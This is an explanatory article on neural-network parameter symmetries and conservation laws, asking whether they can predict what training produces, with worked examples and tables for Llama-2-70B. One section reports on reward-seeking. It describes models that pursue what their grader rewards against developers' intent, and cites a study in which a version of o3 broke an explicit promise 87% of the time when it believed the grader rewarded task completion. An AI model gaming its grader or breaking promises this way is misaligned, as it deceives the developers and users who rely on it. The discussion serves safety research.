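# Symmetries and conserved quantities as predictors of what neural networks learn

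## The prediction problem and the background it needs

A neural network is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers called parameters, or weights. It passes an input, such as an image or a piece of text, through layers of multiplication and addition, with simple nonlinear steps in between, and returns an output. A large language model has billions of parameters. During training, a developer supplies examples of the desired behaviour, and an automatic procedure gradually changes the parameters until the outputs fit the examples.

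Many parameter settings usually fit the training examples equally well, and training arrives at one of them. It matters which one, because two networks that agree on every training example can still disagree on new inputs. Some researchers try to predict where training will end from the network's symmetries, which are changes to the parameters that leave its outputs or its training error unchanged. In an idealised form of training, many symmetries have a corresponding combination of parameters that stays constant. Knowing the value of that combination at the start therefore rules out most of the settings where training could otherwise end.

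In AI safety, the same problem is to predict a model's character rather than its accuracy. Before training a model, developers would like to know whether it will do what they intend or only what earns a high score.

### Parameters, loss and gradient flow

Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) point out in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* that nothing about the training process is hidden. A researcher can write down the architecture (which operations the network performs, and in what order), the data, the objective, the parameters' starting values, which are usually random, and the rule for updating the parameters. The difficulty is in working out how these ingredients interact.

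The objective is normally a training loss, a single number that measures how far the network's outputs are from the desired ones on the training examples. A setting of the parameters that fits the data perfectly has the lowest possible loss, often zero, and counts as a solution. Most training uses some version of gradient descent to reach a solution. For each parameter, the computer works out how steeply the loss would rise if that parameter rose slightly. The list of these slopes is the gradient. The computer then moves every parameter a short distance against its slope and repeats the process. The step size, or learning rate, sets how far the parameters move each time.

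Theorists often replace the discrete steps of gradient descent with gradient flow, the limit as the step size shrinks to zero. In gradient flow, the parameters move continuously downhill at a speed proportional to the gradient. Nobody trains a real network this way, but the mathematics is much simpler, and most of the exact results about symmetry hold only for gradient flow.

Different parameter settings can compute the same function. A tiny network that multiplies its input by one weight and then by another turns x into 6x whether the weights are 2 and 3 or 1 and 6. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) describes another case, in which swapping two neurons in the same layer, along with all their connections, changes the parameters but not the function. Two solutions differ in function only if they give different outputs for at least one input, and those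 are the differences worth predicting.

A network is overparameterised when it has more freedom than the training examples can constrain. Zhao (2026) observes in *From Approximation to Emergence* that once the loss reaches zero, it can no longer distinguish better solutions from worse ones. The training procedure and its starting point therefore determine which solution the network reaches. A training method's tendency to reach some solutions rather than others that fit the data equally well is called its implicit bias. This bias can help or hurt performance on new inputs, depending on the data.

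### Two weights and one training example

The smallest useful example has two weights, w1 and w2. The network takes a pair of numbers (x1, x2) and returns w1·x1 + w2·x2. There is one training example: for the input (1, 2), the output should be 5. Fitting it means finding weights with

w1 + 2·w2 = 5.

One equation cannot determine two unknowns. Its solutions form a straight line that passes through (5, 0), (1, 2), (3.4, 0.8) and infinitely many other points.

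The loss is half the squared error, r²/2, where r = w1 + 2·w2 − 5. Its slope is r in the direction of w1 and 2r in the direction of w2, because the output includes w2 multiplied by 2. Under gradient flow, w1 therefore changes at the rate −r and w2 at the rate −2r, so w2 moves twice as fast as w1 and in the same direction, whatever the error.

Because w2 changes by twice as much as w1, 2·w1 − w2 stays constant. It is a conserved quantity, meaning a function of the parameters that keeps its starting value throughout gradient flow.

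If training starts from (0, 0), the conserved quantity is 0, so training must end where w1 + 2·w2 = 5 and 2·w1 − w2 = 0. The only such point is (1, 2). If training starts from (3, 0) instead, the conserved quantity is 6, so the second equation becomes 2·w1 − w2 = 6 and the end point is (3.4, 0.8). In both runs the error shrinks towards zero in proportion to e^(−5t) at time t, so both reach a solution.

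Ordinary gradient descent travels along the same straight lines in jumps. With a step size of 0.1, each step halves the remaining error:

| Step | Weights, first run | 2·w1 − w2 | Weights, second run | 2·w1 − w2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 0) | 0 | (3, 0) | 6 |
| 1 | (0.5, 1) | 0 | (3.2, 0.4) | 6 |
| 2 | (0.75, 1.5) | 0 | (3.3, 0.6) | 6 |
| 3 | (0.875, 1.75) | 0 | (3.35, 0.7) | 6 |
| Limit | (1, 2) | 0 | (3.4, 0.8) | 6 |

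Both trained networks return 5 on the training input. They also give the same output on every multiple of (1, 2), such as 10 on (2, 4). But on the new input (1, 0), the first returns 1 and the second returns 3.4. Both had the same training data and final loss, so the conserved quantity alone determined what each network learned about this input. If c is the starting value of that quantity, solving the two equations gives final weights of 1 + 0.4c and 2 − 0.2c, so the output on (1, 0) is 1 + 0.4c.

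*Characterizing Implicit Bias in Terms of Optimization Geometry* (Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues, 2018) puts the same result geometrically. For a linear model with this kind of loss, if gradient descent reaches a solution, it reaches the one nearest to its starting point in straight-line distance. The reason is a general form of the one above. The gradient is always a combination of the training inputs, so the weights never move in a direction that the data do not contain. *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Reparametrized Models* (2022) recovers the same rule for gradient flow. From (0, 0), the nearest solution is also the one with the smallest weights, which is why accounts of implicit bias often describe a preference for small solutions. As the second run shows, this preference depends on the starting point as well as the method.

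The symmetry behind the conserved quantity adds 2 to w1 and subtracts 1 from w2, which leaves w1 + 2·w2 unchanged. It is a loss symmetry because it preserves the loss on the given training set, though it changes the output on (1, 0). A functional symmetry is stricter and preserves the output on every input, as replacing 2 times 3 with 1 times 6 does. This distinction comes from the literature on parameter symmetry, and Nguyen and Montúfar (2026) base their analysis on it in *On Parameter Symmetries and Conservation Laws in Gradient Flow*.

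Real networks are harder to predict than this two-weight model for at least two reasons. First, 2·w1 − w2 is constant only because of the particular training input. If we add a second example with input (1, 0), its error changes only w1, so the quantity is no longer constant. Nguyen and Montúfar reserve the term "conservation law" for quantities that stay constant whatever the dataset, and this model has none apart from trivial constants. Networks with several layers do have them, and they typically accompany functional symmetries. Second, a functional symmetry connects weight settings that compute the same function, so knowing the value of its conserved quantity is not enough to predict which function training will find. The quantity can influence the outcome only through the path that training takes, and tracing that influence takes much more work than solving two equations.

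The second difference is that finite steps generally change the conserved quantity in layered networks, whereas in the table they preserve it exactly because every step points in the same direction.

### Noether's theorem and the hope of an analogue

The idea of deriving conserved quantities from symmetries comes from physics. In *Invariant Variation Problems*, Noether (1918) considered systems whose motion follows from a single quantity, the action. She proved that each independent continuous symmetry of the action gives a quantity that stays constant during the motion. For example, momentum is conserved if the laws are the same everywhere in space, and energy is conserved if they don't change over time. Physicists value the theorem because it tells them where a system can go without having to solve its equations of motion.

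Conserved quantities are attractive in machine learning because nobody can solve the equations of motion of a network with millions of parameters. Earlier theory got exact answers mostly by simplifying the network, for example by making it linear or infinitely wide. In *Neural Mechanics*, Kunin, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues (2020) instead looked for combinations of parameters that symmetry makes simple, even when the individual parameters move chaotically. These symmetries come from the architecture, so they are present for any dataset. The researchers proved that a broad class of symmetries has conserved quantities under gradient flow, and showed that the finite step sizes of actual training break this conservation.

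The analogy with physics is loose. Noether's theorem was not made for systems like gradient flow, which has no momentum and only moves downhill. Nguyen and Montúfar show that some symmetries of a network bring no new conserved quantity. Even where conserved quantities exist, they do not fully determine training. Głuch and Urbanke (2021) state in *Noether* that symmetry alone does not specify the path of training, although each additional symmetry restricts it further. The two-weight model is a special case in which one conserved quantity and one training example leave exactly one point.

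### The same score for different reasons

A disposition is a stable pattern in how a model behaves, including in situations that its training did not cover. The dispositions that matter most for safety concern whom or what the model serves. Developers train language models partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, an automated grader scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The resulting model might follow its developers' intent, or it might be reward-seeking, meaning that it does whatever it believes its grader rewards, even against the intent of users or developers.

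Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, explain why it is hard to distinguish these two models through training. Whenever the grader rewards what the developers want, both models do the same thing and receive the same score. They behave differently only when the model believes that the grader rewards something other than what the developers want, or when no grader is present. The same team's blog post, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), describes an older and simpler case, in which a game-playing agent was rewarded for collecting a coin that always lay at the right-hand end of the level. The agent learned to run to the right rather than to seek the coin. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) gives an example closer to current practice. A model trained to judge whether computer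 code is correct, using labels that are always right, may learn to report either the truth or what a human engineer would say, since both policies fit the training data perfectly.

This is the two-weight problem again, with (1, 0) corresponding to the situation where the two policies behave differently. More examples of the familiar kind do not help, just as adding the input (2, 4) with target 10 would not change the line of solutions. Adding (1, 0) to the training set with the right answer solves the problem in the small model. Reward-seeking is harder to fix this way because every reinforcement-learning example comes with a grader. If the grader rewards the intended behaviour, a capable reward-seeker will produce it too. A grader mistake is worse, because training then favours the reward-seeker over the model that did what its developers wanted.

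When Højmark and colleagues gave a late training version of OpenAI's o3 model false beliefs about its grader, it broke an explicit promise 87% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. Nobody has a counterpart of 2·w1 − w2 for such a model, a quantity that a developer could compute at the start of training to predict which disposition the model will develop.

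### When a prediction counts as a success

It is easy to explain a trained network after the fact. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, complain that AI researchers describe in great detail how a model behaves after training but rarely say beforehand what they expect it to do. The main exception they name is the scaling law, a fitted curve that forecasts a language model's loss from its size and computing budget. Loss is an average over familiar data, though, and two models with equal loss can have different dispositions. A prediction of what a network will learn should meet four conditions:

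1. It comes before training, and uses only what is known then: the architecture, the data, the starting values and the training procedure.
2. It concerns behaviour on new inputs, where solutions that fit the data can differ.
3. It holds on training runs that played no part in building it, including runs with other random starting values.
4. It beats a simple baseline, such as the guess that a new run will turn out like the average of earlier ones.

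The first condition is stricter than some current research requires. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) aims to predict how an agent behaves in unfamiliar situations from its training history and its behaviour in familiar ones. Such predictions would be useful, but they rely partly on evidence that is available only after training. The third condition addresses a known weakness of the field. Biderman and colleagues cite findings that changed with the random seed (the number that fixes a run's random choices) and behaviours that appeared in one model but not in another trained on slightly different data.

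The fourth is the easiest to neglect, and the two-weight model shows why it is needed. For a third run starting from (−1, 2), the conserved quantity is −4, so the formula predicts an output of 1 − 1.6 = −0.6 on the input (1, 0). This is exactly right, since gradient flow ends at (−0.6, 2.8). The average of the first two runs, 2.2, is wrong by 2.8. But simply guessing that training will leave the output on (1, 0) unchanged gives −1, which is wrong by only 0.4. The same guess is also wrong by 0.4 on the run from (3, 0). A roughly correct theory could therefore look impressive next to the average and still do worse than assuming that the output stays the same.

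## Listing a network's symmetries

Any such prediction starts with a list of the network's symmetries. The list has to separate functional symmetries, which preserve the output on every input, from those that preserve only the loss on one training set. Every functional symmetry also preserves the loss, but a symmetry that preserves the loss often changes the output on some inputs.

### Same function or only the same loss

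The two-weight model's only functional symmetry is the trivial one, which leaves both weights unchanged. Its output on (1, 0) is w1 and its output on (0, 1) is w2, so changing either weight changes the output on at least one of these inputs. The line of solutions to w1 + 2·w2 = 5 therefore comes from a loss symmetry.

Changing a network's parameters along a functional symmetry never changes its behaviour, so a forecast of behaviour can ignore where along the symmetry training stops. The stopping point matters for a loss symmetry, because moving along one can change what the network does on new inputs. Functional symmetries follow from the architecture alone, so they can be listed before the training data is known. Loss symmetries depend on that data, and adding one example can remove them.

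Some symmetries change a network's outputs without changing the loss on any dataset. Zhao and colleagues, in their survey of parameter symmetry, give the example of a network trained only on the dot products between its outputs for pairs of inputs. The outputs (1, 0) and (1, 1) have dot product 1. Rotating both by a quarter turn gives (0, 1) and (−1, 1), whose dot product is also 1. Nguyen and Montúfar show that this cannot happen if, for any two different predictions, the loss differs on at least one target, as it does with squared error.

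### The common types

The best-known functional symmetry involves the ReLU, a nonlinear function that keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. A hidden neuron with a single input x contributes v·ReLU(u·x + b) to the output, where u is its incoming weight, v its outgoing weight and b its bias, a constant added to the weighted input. Multiplying u and b by a positive number c and dividing v by c leaves this contribution unchanged, because ReLU(c·z) = c·ReLU(z). With u = 2, b = 1 and v = 3, the input 1 gives 3 × 3 = 9. Doubling u and b and halving v gives 1.5 × 6 = 9. Each hidden neuron can be rescaled separately, so a layer of 100 neurons has 100 independent scaling symmetries. If the neuron uses the tanh function instead, the only such change is to flip the signs of u, b and v together.

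Weights that feed a normalisation layer have more freedom. Batch normalisation takes a neuron's values over a batch of examples, subtracts their mean and divides by their standard deviation. The values 1, 2 and 3 become about −1.22, 0 and 1.22. If the incoming weights and bias double, the values become 2, 4 and 6, and normalising them gives the same three numbers. Nothing else in the network has to compensate. (Software adds a tiny constant to the denominator, so in practice the symmetry is very slightly inexact.)

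A softmax turns a list of numbers into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. Adding the same amount to every number multiplies the numerator and the denominator by the same factor, so the probabilities don't change. For example, the inputs 1 and 2 give probabilities of 0.27 and 0.73, and so do 11 and 12. Adding the same vector to every row of the weight matrix that feeds the softmax shifts all of its inputs equally, so this also leaves the probabilities unchanged. Kunin and colleagues call this a translation symmetry.

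When two matrices act in succession with nothing nonlinear between them, any invertible matrix G can go in the gap along with its inverse:

W2·W1 = (W2·G⁻¹)·(G·W1).

Attention contains two such pairs. It moves information between tokens (words or pieces of words) in a transformer, the architecture behind current language models. Each attention head computes a query, a key and a value for every token. The dot product of one token's query with another token's key determines how much of the second token's value reaches the first, and an output matrix then processes the result. Suppose the query is (1, 2) and the key is (4, 1), so their dot product is 6. If we add the second coordinate of every query to its first, this query becomes (3, 2). If we also subtract the first coordinate of every key from its second, this key becomes (4, −3), and the dot product is still 12 − 6 = 6.

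Morrow (2026), in *Multi-Head Self Attention is a Parameter Identification Mechanism*, counts these changes. If queries and keys have D coordinates, each head has D² independent directions in which its query and key weights can move without affecting the output. For D = 64 in a model of width 768, that is 4,096 directions among 98,304 query and key weights, or about 4%. The value and output matrices have a symmetry of the same form.

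Finally, reordering the neurons in a layer, along with their connections, doesn't change the function the network computes. Ten neurons have 10! = 3,628,800 equivalent orderings. Attention heads can be reordered in the same way. Reordering is discrete rather than continuous, so it gives no conserved quantity, but it complicates comparisons between separately trained networks.

### What survives in a current transformer

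Biases are easy to accommodate. Kim (2026) notes in *Same Function, Different Trajectory* that the query, key and value biases have to change along with their matrices, since changing the matrices alone generally alters the function. In a standard attention layer, however, the key bias has no effect whatever its value, because it adds the same amount to all of a query's scores and the softmax removes that amount.

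That stops being true with rotary position encoding, which most current language models use to represent word order. It splits each query and key into pairs of coordinates and rotates each pair by an angle that depends on the token's position. The key bias then contributes a different amount at each position. Fewer matrices can also be inserted between queries and keys without changing the scores. In the example above, suppose the encoding turns the key by 90 degrees relative to the query. The original key (4, 1) becomes (−1, 4) and has a score of 7 with the original query, but the altered key (4, −3) becomes (3, 4) and has a score of 17 with the altered query. Only changes that commute with the rotations still work, which means rotating and scaling each pair separately. That leaves D directions per head instead of D². In *Functional Equivalence in Attention*, Tran, Bui and colleagues (2026)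 prove that, for almost all weight values, the only functional symmetries of such an attention layer are these changes, the free matrix between values and outputs, and the reordering of heads.

In grouped-query attention, several query heads share one key head and one value head to save memory, so all the heads in a group must use the same inserted matrix. *GaugeQuant* (2026) uses the value-output version of this symmetry to rotate a model's weights into a form that is easier to compress. It does not use the query-key version, because rotary encoding leaves too few free parameters to be useful.

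Gated activations limit which of a neuron's weights can be rescaled. Many current models use SwiGLU, in which each hidden neuron multiplies a linear "up" value by a gate value that has passed through a smooth curve called Swish. Multiplying the neuron's up weights by a constant and dividing its outgoing "down" weights by the same constant leaves the output unchanged. The gate weights can't be rescaled this way because doubling Swish's input doesn't double its output: Swish(2) is 1.76, while twice Swish(1) is 1.46. *Dead-Direction Conditioners* (2026) treats the remaining symmetry as identical in structure to the ReLU one. GELU, the ungated smooth curve used in GPT-2, has no rescaling symmetry. In a mixture-of-experts model, where each token passes through only a few of many feed-forward blocks, each block has its own rescaling symmetries.

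RMS normalisation divides a vector by its root-mean-square size. Transformers apply it to the residual stream, the running vector for each token to which every block adds its output. This leaves the symmetries inside each block intact and allows a much larger one, since rotating a vector does not change its size. *ARO* (2026) explains that applying the same rotation to every matrix that reads from or writes to the stream leaves the model's function exactly the same. The older layer normalisation also subtracts the mean, which singles out one direction, so the weights must be rewritten before this symmetry holds. Some models also normalise each query and key. The query and key matrices can then be rescaled independently, whereas otherwise scaling one up requires scaling the other down.

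For Llama-2-70B, a 2023 model from Meta with 64 query heads, 8 key-value heads and 128 coordinates per head, these rules leave the following:

| Symmetry | Form that survives | Independent directions |
|---|---|---|
| Matrix between queries and keys | Rotation and scaling of each coordinate pair, shared by a group | 1,024 per layer |
| Matrix between values and outputs | Any invertible matrix, shared by a group | 131,072 per layer |
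| Rescaling a neuron | Up weights against down weights | 1 per hidden neuron |
| Scaling before normalisation | Everything that writes to the residual stream, together | 1 in the model |
| Rotating the residual stream | Every matrix that touches the stream, together | 33,550,336 in the model |
| Shifting softmax inputs | Final layer only | 8,192 in the model |
| Reordering | Hidden neurons, and heads within the group structure | None |

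Without grouping or rotary encoding, the first row would be 1,048,576.

### Symmetries that hold only for some data

Some symmetries depend on which neurons are active. Suppose every training input lies between 0 and 2, and one neuron contributes v·ReLU(x − 3). The neuron is dead on the training data, meaning it always outputs zero, so changing v doesn't change the loss. But on a new input of 5, the neuron contributes 2 if v = 1 and 200 if v = 100. The gradient for v is zero throughout training, so training doesn't favor either value.

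Neurons that are active on all the training data have a different symmetry. ReLU leaves their values unchanged on that data, so they act as a linear layer and can be replaced by linear combinations of one another if the outgoing weights are adjusted to match. For example, on inputs between 0 and 2, ReLU(x + 1) + 3·ReLU(x + 2) and ReLU(2x + 3) + 2·ReLU(x + 2) both equal 4x + 7. At x = −1.75, the first neuron in each network is inactive, and the networks return different values, 0.75 and 0.5.

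A dead neuron can also give a functional symmetry. In their survey, Zhao and colleagues describe a neuron ReLU(a·x + b) with a = 0, which outputs zero on every input whether b is 0 or −1. No rescaling or reordering turns one setting into the other. They report that such hidden symmetries become less common in wider networks and more common in deeper ones.

Loss symmetries also exist without any switching on and off. *Discovering Symmetries in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and colleagues, 2026) gives a recipe for networks with one hidden layer and more hidden neurons than training examples. In a network with 10 inputs, 100 hidden neurons and one output, trained on 20 examples, 20 of the hidden neurons serve as compensators, and the weights of the other 80 can change in any way. If the compensators' responses to the examples are linearly independent, solving 20 linear equations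 gives them new outgoing weights that restore the old outputs on all 20 examples. This gives 880 independent directions in a network with 1,100 weights, but the outputs on other examples can change.

### Automated discovery

Deriving symmetries by hand for each new architecture is slow and may miss some. Zhao, Dehmamy and colleagues (2024), in *Symmetry Discovery in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, proposed learning them instead. In the full 2026 version, an auxiliary network takes the original network's parameters and a batch of data and produces a change to the parameters. Training penalises changes that alter the original network's output, pairs of changes whose combination doesn't match applying them in succession, and leaving the parameters unchanged.

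The method recovered the known symmetries of small linear and ReLU networks. In a small sigmoid network with one fixed input, it changed the selected weights by a median of 12% while almost exactly preserving the output. The same changes had much larger effects on fresh inputs, so the symmetry it found was a loss symmetry. In one layer of Pythia-1B, a language model with about a billion parameters, the method's changes made the outputs on a fixed 16-token text drift about 129 times less than a random change of similar size did.

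This is good evidence that the method can find loss symmetries in a real language model, but only on a small scale. The Pythia edits changed the selected weights by a median of 0.069% and preserved the output on one short text. The experiment does not reveal a new functional symmetry of transformers, and a search of this kind could not show that none remain undiscovered.

### Checking the list

If a symmetry changes the parameters gradually while keeping the loss constant, the loss has no slope in the direction in which the parameters start to move. That direction is therefore perpendicular to the gradient, meaning that their dot product is zero. Nguyen and Montúfar also prove the converse, that a smooth family of transformations is a symmetry if this condition holds at every parameter setting.

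For example, if a ReLU neuron without a bias has incoming weight u = 2, outgoing weight v = 3, input 1 and target 5, its output is 6 and its error is 1. The gradient of half the squared error with respect to (u, v) is then (3, 2). Rescaling initially moves the weights in the direction (u, −v), which here is (2, −3). The dot product of the gradient and this direction is 6 − 6 = 0, as the symmetry requires. With a GELU in place of the ReLU, the dot product is about 0.56, so the check correctly rejects the symmetry.

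A test for a functional symmetry should use random inputs and targets rather than the training set. In the two-weight model, the direction (2, −1) passes on the training input (1, 2), where the gradient is a multiple of (1, 2), but fails on (1, 0), where the gradient is a multiple of (1, 0). The test should also use several random parameter settings, since a symmetry that depends on dead neurons may pass at one setting and fail at another. It should leave out any penalty on the size of the weights, because rescaling changes such penalties. Rounding errors make the result tiny rather than exactly zero, so a random direction is a useful comparison. For a reordering, which has no direction, the test is to reorder the neurons and compare outputs.

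Morrow ran a version of this check while training a small language model with nanoGPT, a public training program. The gradient for the key biases was numerically zero with every optimiser tried, as expected from the softmax argument.

The perpendicularity check only rejects false symmetries, but a researcher can detect missing ones by counting. Nguyen and Montúfar show that the number of independent gradual symmetries equals the number of parameters minus the number of independent gradients that all possible examples can produce, wherever these counts do not change from point to point. If the result is larger than the number of independent gradual symmetries on the list, the list is incomplete.

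For example, a linear network made of two 2-by-2 matrices has eight parameters, but its function depends only on the four entries of their product. Random examples produce four independent gradients, leaving four symmetries. A list that included only the separate rescaling of the two hidden neurons would miss two symmetries, which come from mixing those neurons.

The count needs enough data, because with too few examples, loss symmetries look like functional ones. In the two-weight model, the training example alone gives one independent gradient and so one symmetry, but a second random example removes that symmetry. The researcher should keep adding examples until the number of independent gradients stops rising. This is practical for a small network or a single block, but not for all the parameters of a large language model at once. A complete list for each block also doesn't guarantee a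 complete list for the model. Tran and colleagues know of no complete account of the symmetries across a deep model's layers.

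## Deriving and counting the conserved quantities

Because the gradient of the loss is perpendicular to every symmetry direction, gradient flow never moves the parameters along one. This gives a conserved quantity whenever the symmetry direction is itself the gradient of some function h of the parameters. Write θ for the list of all parameters, L for the loss and ∇ for a gradient. Then h changes at the rate

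dh/dt = ∇h · dθ/dt = −∇h · ∇L = 0.

The last step holds because ∇h is the symmetry direction. Finding a conservation law therefore means finding a function whose gradient matches the direction of a symmetry on the list.

### The standard laws

The ReLU neuron from the earlier example has incoming weight u = 2, outgoing weight v = 3, input 1 and target 5. Its rescaling direction, (u, −v), is the gradient of (u² − v²)/2, so gradient flow keeps u² − v² at its starting value, −5. The gradient of the loss starts at (3, 2), so u initially falls at rate 3 and v at rate 2. Both u² and v² therefore fall at rate 12, and their difference stays the same. Training ends where u·v = 5 and u² − v² = −5, at about u = 1.76 and v = 2.84.

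The same law holds for a neuron with many connections. The sum of the squares of its incoming weights and bias, minus the sum of the squares of its outgoing weights, is constant. This difference is called the imbalance.

For weights w that feed a normalisation layer, the symmetry direction is w itself. This is the gradient of |w|²/2, so the length of w stays fixed, and weights that start at (3, 4) stay on a circle of radius 5. For a softmax, the symmetry adds the same amount to every weight leaving one input. Its direction is (1, 1, …, 1), which is the gradient of the sum of those weights, so their sum stays fixed. If they start at 0.2, 0.5 and −0.1, their sum stays at 0.6 as they change.

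Kunin and colleagues derived these three laws from one theorem. Only the fixed sum survives finite steps exactly.

Two linear layers have a larger set of laws. Suppose the network computes U·Vᵀ·x, where column k of V holds the incoming weights of hidden neuron k and column k of U holds its outgoing weights. Gradient flow keeps every entry of the matrix UᵀU − VᵀV constant. The diagonal entries are the neurons' imbalances with the sign reversed. Each off-diagonal entry takes the dot product of two neurons' outgoing weights and subtracts the dot product of their incoming weights. If U has columns (2, 1) and (0, 1) and V is the identity matrix, then

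UᵀU − VᵀV = [5 1; 1 1] − [1 0; 0 1] = [4 1; 1 0],

with a semicolon between rows. The two off-diagonal entries are always equal, so this network has three conserved numbers: 4, 1 and 0.

Głuch and Urbanke derived the ReLU and linear laws by adapting Noether's theorem to learning algorithms. Yang and Ziyin (2025), in *An Equivariance Toolbox for Learning Dynamics*, derived both laws from a single identity that also constrains the curvature of the loss. For example, the loss at a solution has no curvature along a symmetry direction.

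### Four symmetries, three laws

The linear network with two 2-by-2 matrices has four independent symmetries, as shown in the previous section. One stretches the first hidden neuron, one stretches the second, one stretches a mixture of the two, and one rotates the two neurons into each other. Nguyen and Montúfar match the three stretches to the three conserved numbers and show that the rotation doesn't give another.

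The rotation fails because its direction is not a gradient. A gradient points uphill, so a function with this gradient would have to rise all the way around a circle and still return to its starting height, which is impossible. A smooth direction can be a gradient only if component i changes with parameter j at the same rate as component j changes with parameter i. In two dimensions, the rotation direction at the point (a, b) is (−b, a), and these rates are −1 and 1.

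Dividing the direction by a suitable function can sometimes turn it into a gradient. If a loss depends on two weights a and b only through a² + b², gradient flow moves them along a straight line through the origin. The angle of (a, b) is then constant, and its gradient is the rotation direction divided by a² + b². No such function exists for the 2-by-2 network, but proving that requires the counting rule below.

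In physics, rotational symmetry implies conservation of angular momentum, which depends on both position and velocity. In gradient flow, however, the parameters alone determine the velocity. The closest counterpart to Noether's conserved quantity is the dot product of the velocity and the symmetry direction, which is zero for every symmetry and every starting point. This restricts how the parameters can move but does not distinguish one training run from another.

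Kunin and colleagues instead take the dot product of the parameters with the symmetry direction, and prove that it is constant if the symmetry meets an extra condition. This gives u² − v² for rescaling. For the rotation it gives zero everywhere, which places no constraint on the parameters. The formula can also miss a conserved quantity. Nguyen and Montúfar consider a network that multiplies its input by w1·e^(2·w2). Its symmetry direction is (−2·w1, 1), the gradient of w2 − w1², so w2 − w1² is constant. The dot product with the parameters is w2 − 2·w1², which is not constant.

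### The counting rule

*Abide by the Law and Follow the Flow* (Marcotte, Gribonval and Peyré, 2023) gives a general rule for counting independent conservation laws, which researchers can use to check whether they have found them all. The number of independent laws equals the number of parameters minus the number of directions in which training could ever move the parameters, using any dataset or sequence of datasets. This holds if the number of directions is the same at all nearby parameter settings. Laws are independent if none is a function of the others, so the square of an imbalance doesn't count as a new law.

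The 2-by-2 network has eight parameters, and its possible gradients span four directions. Training on different examples in turn can also move the parameters in a direction that no single gradient provides, much as a driver can shift a car sideways by combining forward and backward moves with turns of the wheel. The network therefore has fewer than the four laws that subtracting four from eight would suggest.

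To see this, start with U and V both equal to the identity matrix. Every possible gradient there changes V by the transpose of its change to U, so no single gradient can rotate V and leave U alone. Now make four short moves, each lasting 0.1 units of time:

1. Raise the first output on the input (1, 0).
2. Raise the first output on the input (0, 1).
3. Lower the first output on (1, 0).
4. Lower the first output on (0, 1).

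U returns to within 0.001 of where it began, but V has turned by about 0.01 radians. This is a fifth direction.

The Lie algebra generated by the gradients contains all such combined moves. The number of conservation laws is the number of parameters minus the algebra's dimension at a given parameter setting. For this network, Marcotte and colleagues' formula gives a dimension of 5, and further combinations don't increase it, so there are 8 − 5 = 3 laws and the rotation can't supply a fourth.

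In a two-layer ReLU network without biases, combined moves add no new directions. A network with n outputs, m inputs and r hidden neurons has (n + m)·r weights, and its gradients span (n + m − 1)·r directions. This leaves r conservation laws, one imbalance per hidden neuron. Marcotte and colleagues used this kind of count to prove that the known laws are complete for two-layer linear and ReLU networks. For deeper networks they have only numerical evidence, from a computer count on small examples that found no additional laws.

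### Laws for current architectures

A skip connection adds a block's input to its output. *Transformative or Conservative?* (Marcotte, Gribonval and Peyré, 2025) shows that this leaves the block's conservation laws unchanged, because the added input doesn't depend on the block's parameters and so doesn't affect the gradient with respect to them. The paper also proves that a residual convolutional network has no conservation law involving only the outgoing weights of one block and the incoming weights of the next. Rescaling those two sets of weights against each other would not be a symmetry, because the skip connection carries part of the signal past both.

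Laws that link whole blocks can still exist in special cases. In a network with one input, two residual blocks and four weights with suitable signs, every possible gradient points along the same line, so there are 4 − 1 = 3 laws instead of just the two block imbalances. Marcotte and colleagues found no such extra laws in numerical tests of two-block networks with more than one input.

The conservation laws for attention resemble those for two linear layers. A head with D query coordinates has D² query-key symmetries, of which D(D + 1)/2 give laws. With D = 64, 2,080 of the 4,096 symmetries give laws, and the other 2,016 are rotations, which give none. Marcotte and colleagues proved in 2025 that these laws and their counterparts for values and outputs form a complete list for a single head, but they left the case of several heads open.

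*Conservation Laws for Modern Neural Architectures* (Tran, Bui and colleagues, 2026) offered a proof for attention with several heads. Nguyen and Montúfar point out that the proof lacks a step and prove the result another way for grouped-query attention, which includes ordinary multi-head attention as a special case. Their result holds near parameter settings where the matrices have full rank and the heads differ.

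Tran and colleagues also study several components of current language models. With rotary position encoding, the only remaining conserved quantity for each pair of query and key coordinates is the difference between the squared sizes of their weights. In a SwiGLU layer, the difference between the squares of each hidden neuron's down weights and up weights is conserved, and no conserved quantity involves the gate weights. A feed-forward layer with GELU or SiLU (also called Swish) has no conserved quantities except constants.

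In a mixture-of-experts model with softmax routing, each expert keeps its own conservation laws, and the sum of the routing vectors is also constant. Tran and colleagues state the same for routing with normalised sigmoids, but the sum can't be constant there. If two experts score 0 and 1, the first gets 41% of the weight, and adding 1 to both scores raises its share to 45%. This shift changes the output, so it isn't a symmetry.

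Nguyen and Montúfar prove that conservation laws for a single component also hold in a larger network whenever the network depends on that component only through the function it computes. This result also covers low-rank adaptation, which fine-tunes a model by training two thin matrices, A and B, and adding their product A·B to frozen weights. The quantity AᵀA − B·Bᵀ stays constant during training.

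For Llama-2-70B, whose symmetries the previous section listed, these results give the following:

| Symmetry | Independent directions | Known laws |
|---|---|---|
| Matrix between queries and keys | 1,024 per layer | 512 per layer |
| Matrix between values and outputs | 131,072 per layer | 66,048 per layer |
| Rescaling a neuron | 1 per hidden neuron | 1 per hidden neuron |
| Scaling before normalisation | 1 in the model | 1 in the model |
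| Rotating the residual stream | 33,550,336 in the model | None |
| Shifting softmax inputs | 8,192 in the model | 8,192 in the model |

The model has 80 layers with 28,672 hidden neurons each, and about 7.6 million known conservation laws in total. It has about 69 billion parameters, or roughly 9,000 per known law.

### What nobody has counted

Nobody has a complete count of the laws for a whole transformer, so there may be more. Tran and colleagues' proofs rely on extending the network's formula to complex numbers, which fails when layer normalisation introduces square roots or when one attention layer feeds another. Nguyen and Montúfar can assemble a complete list from a network's components, but only if the whole network's function determines what each component computes. Multiplying matrices violates this condition, since many pairs of matrices have the same product.

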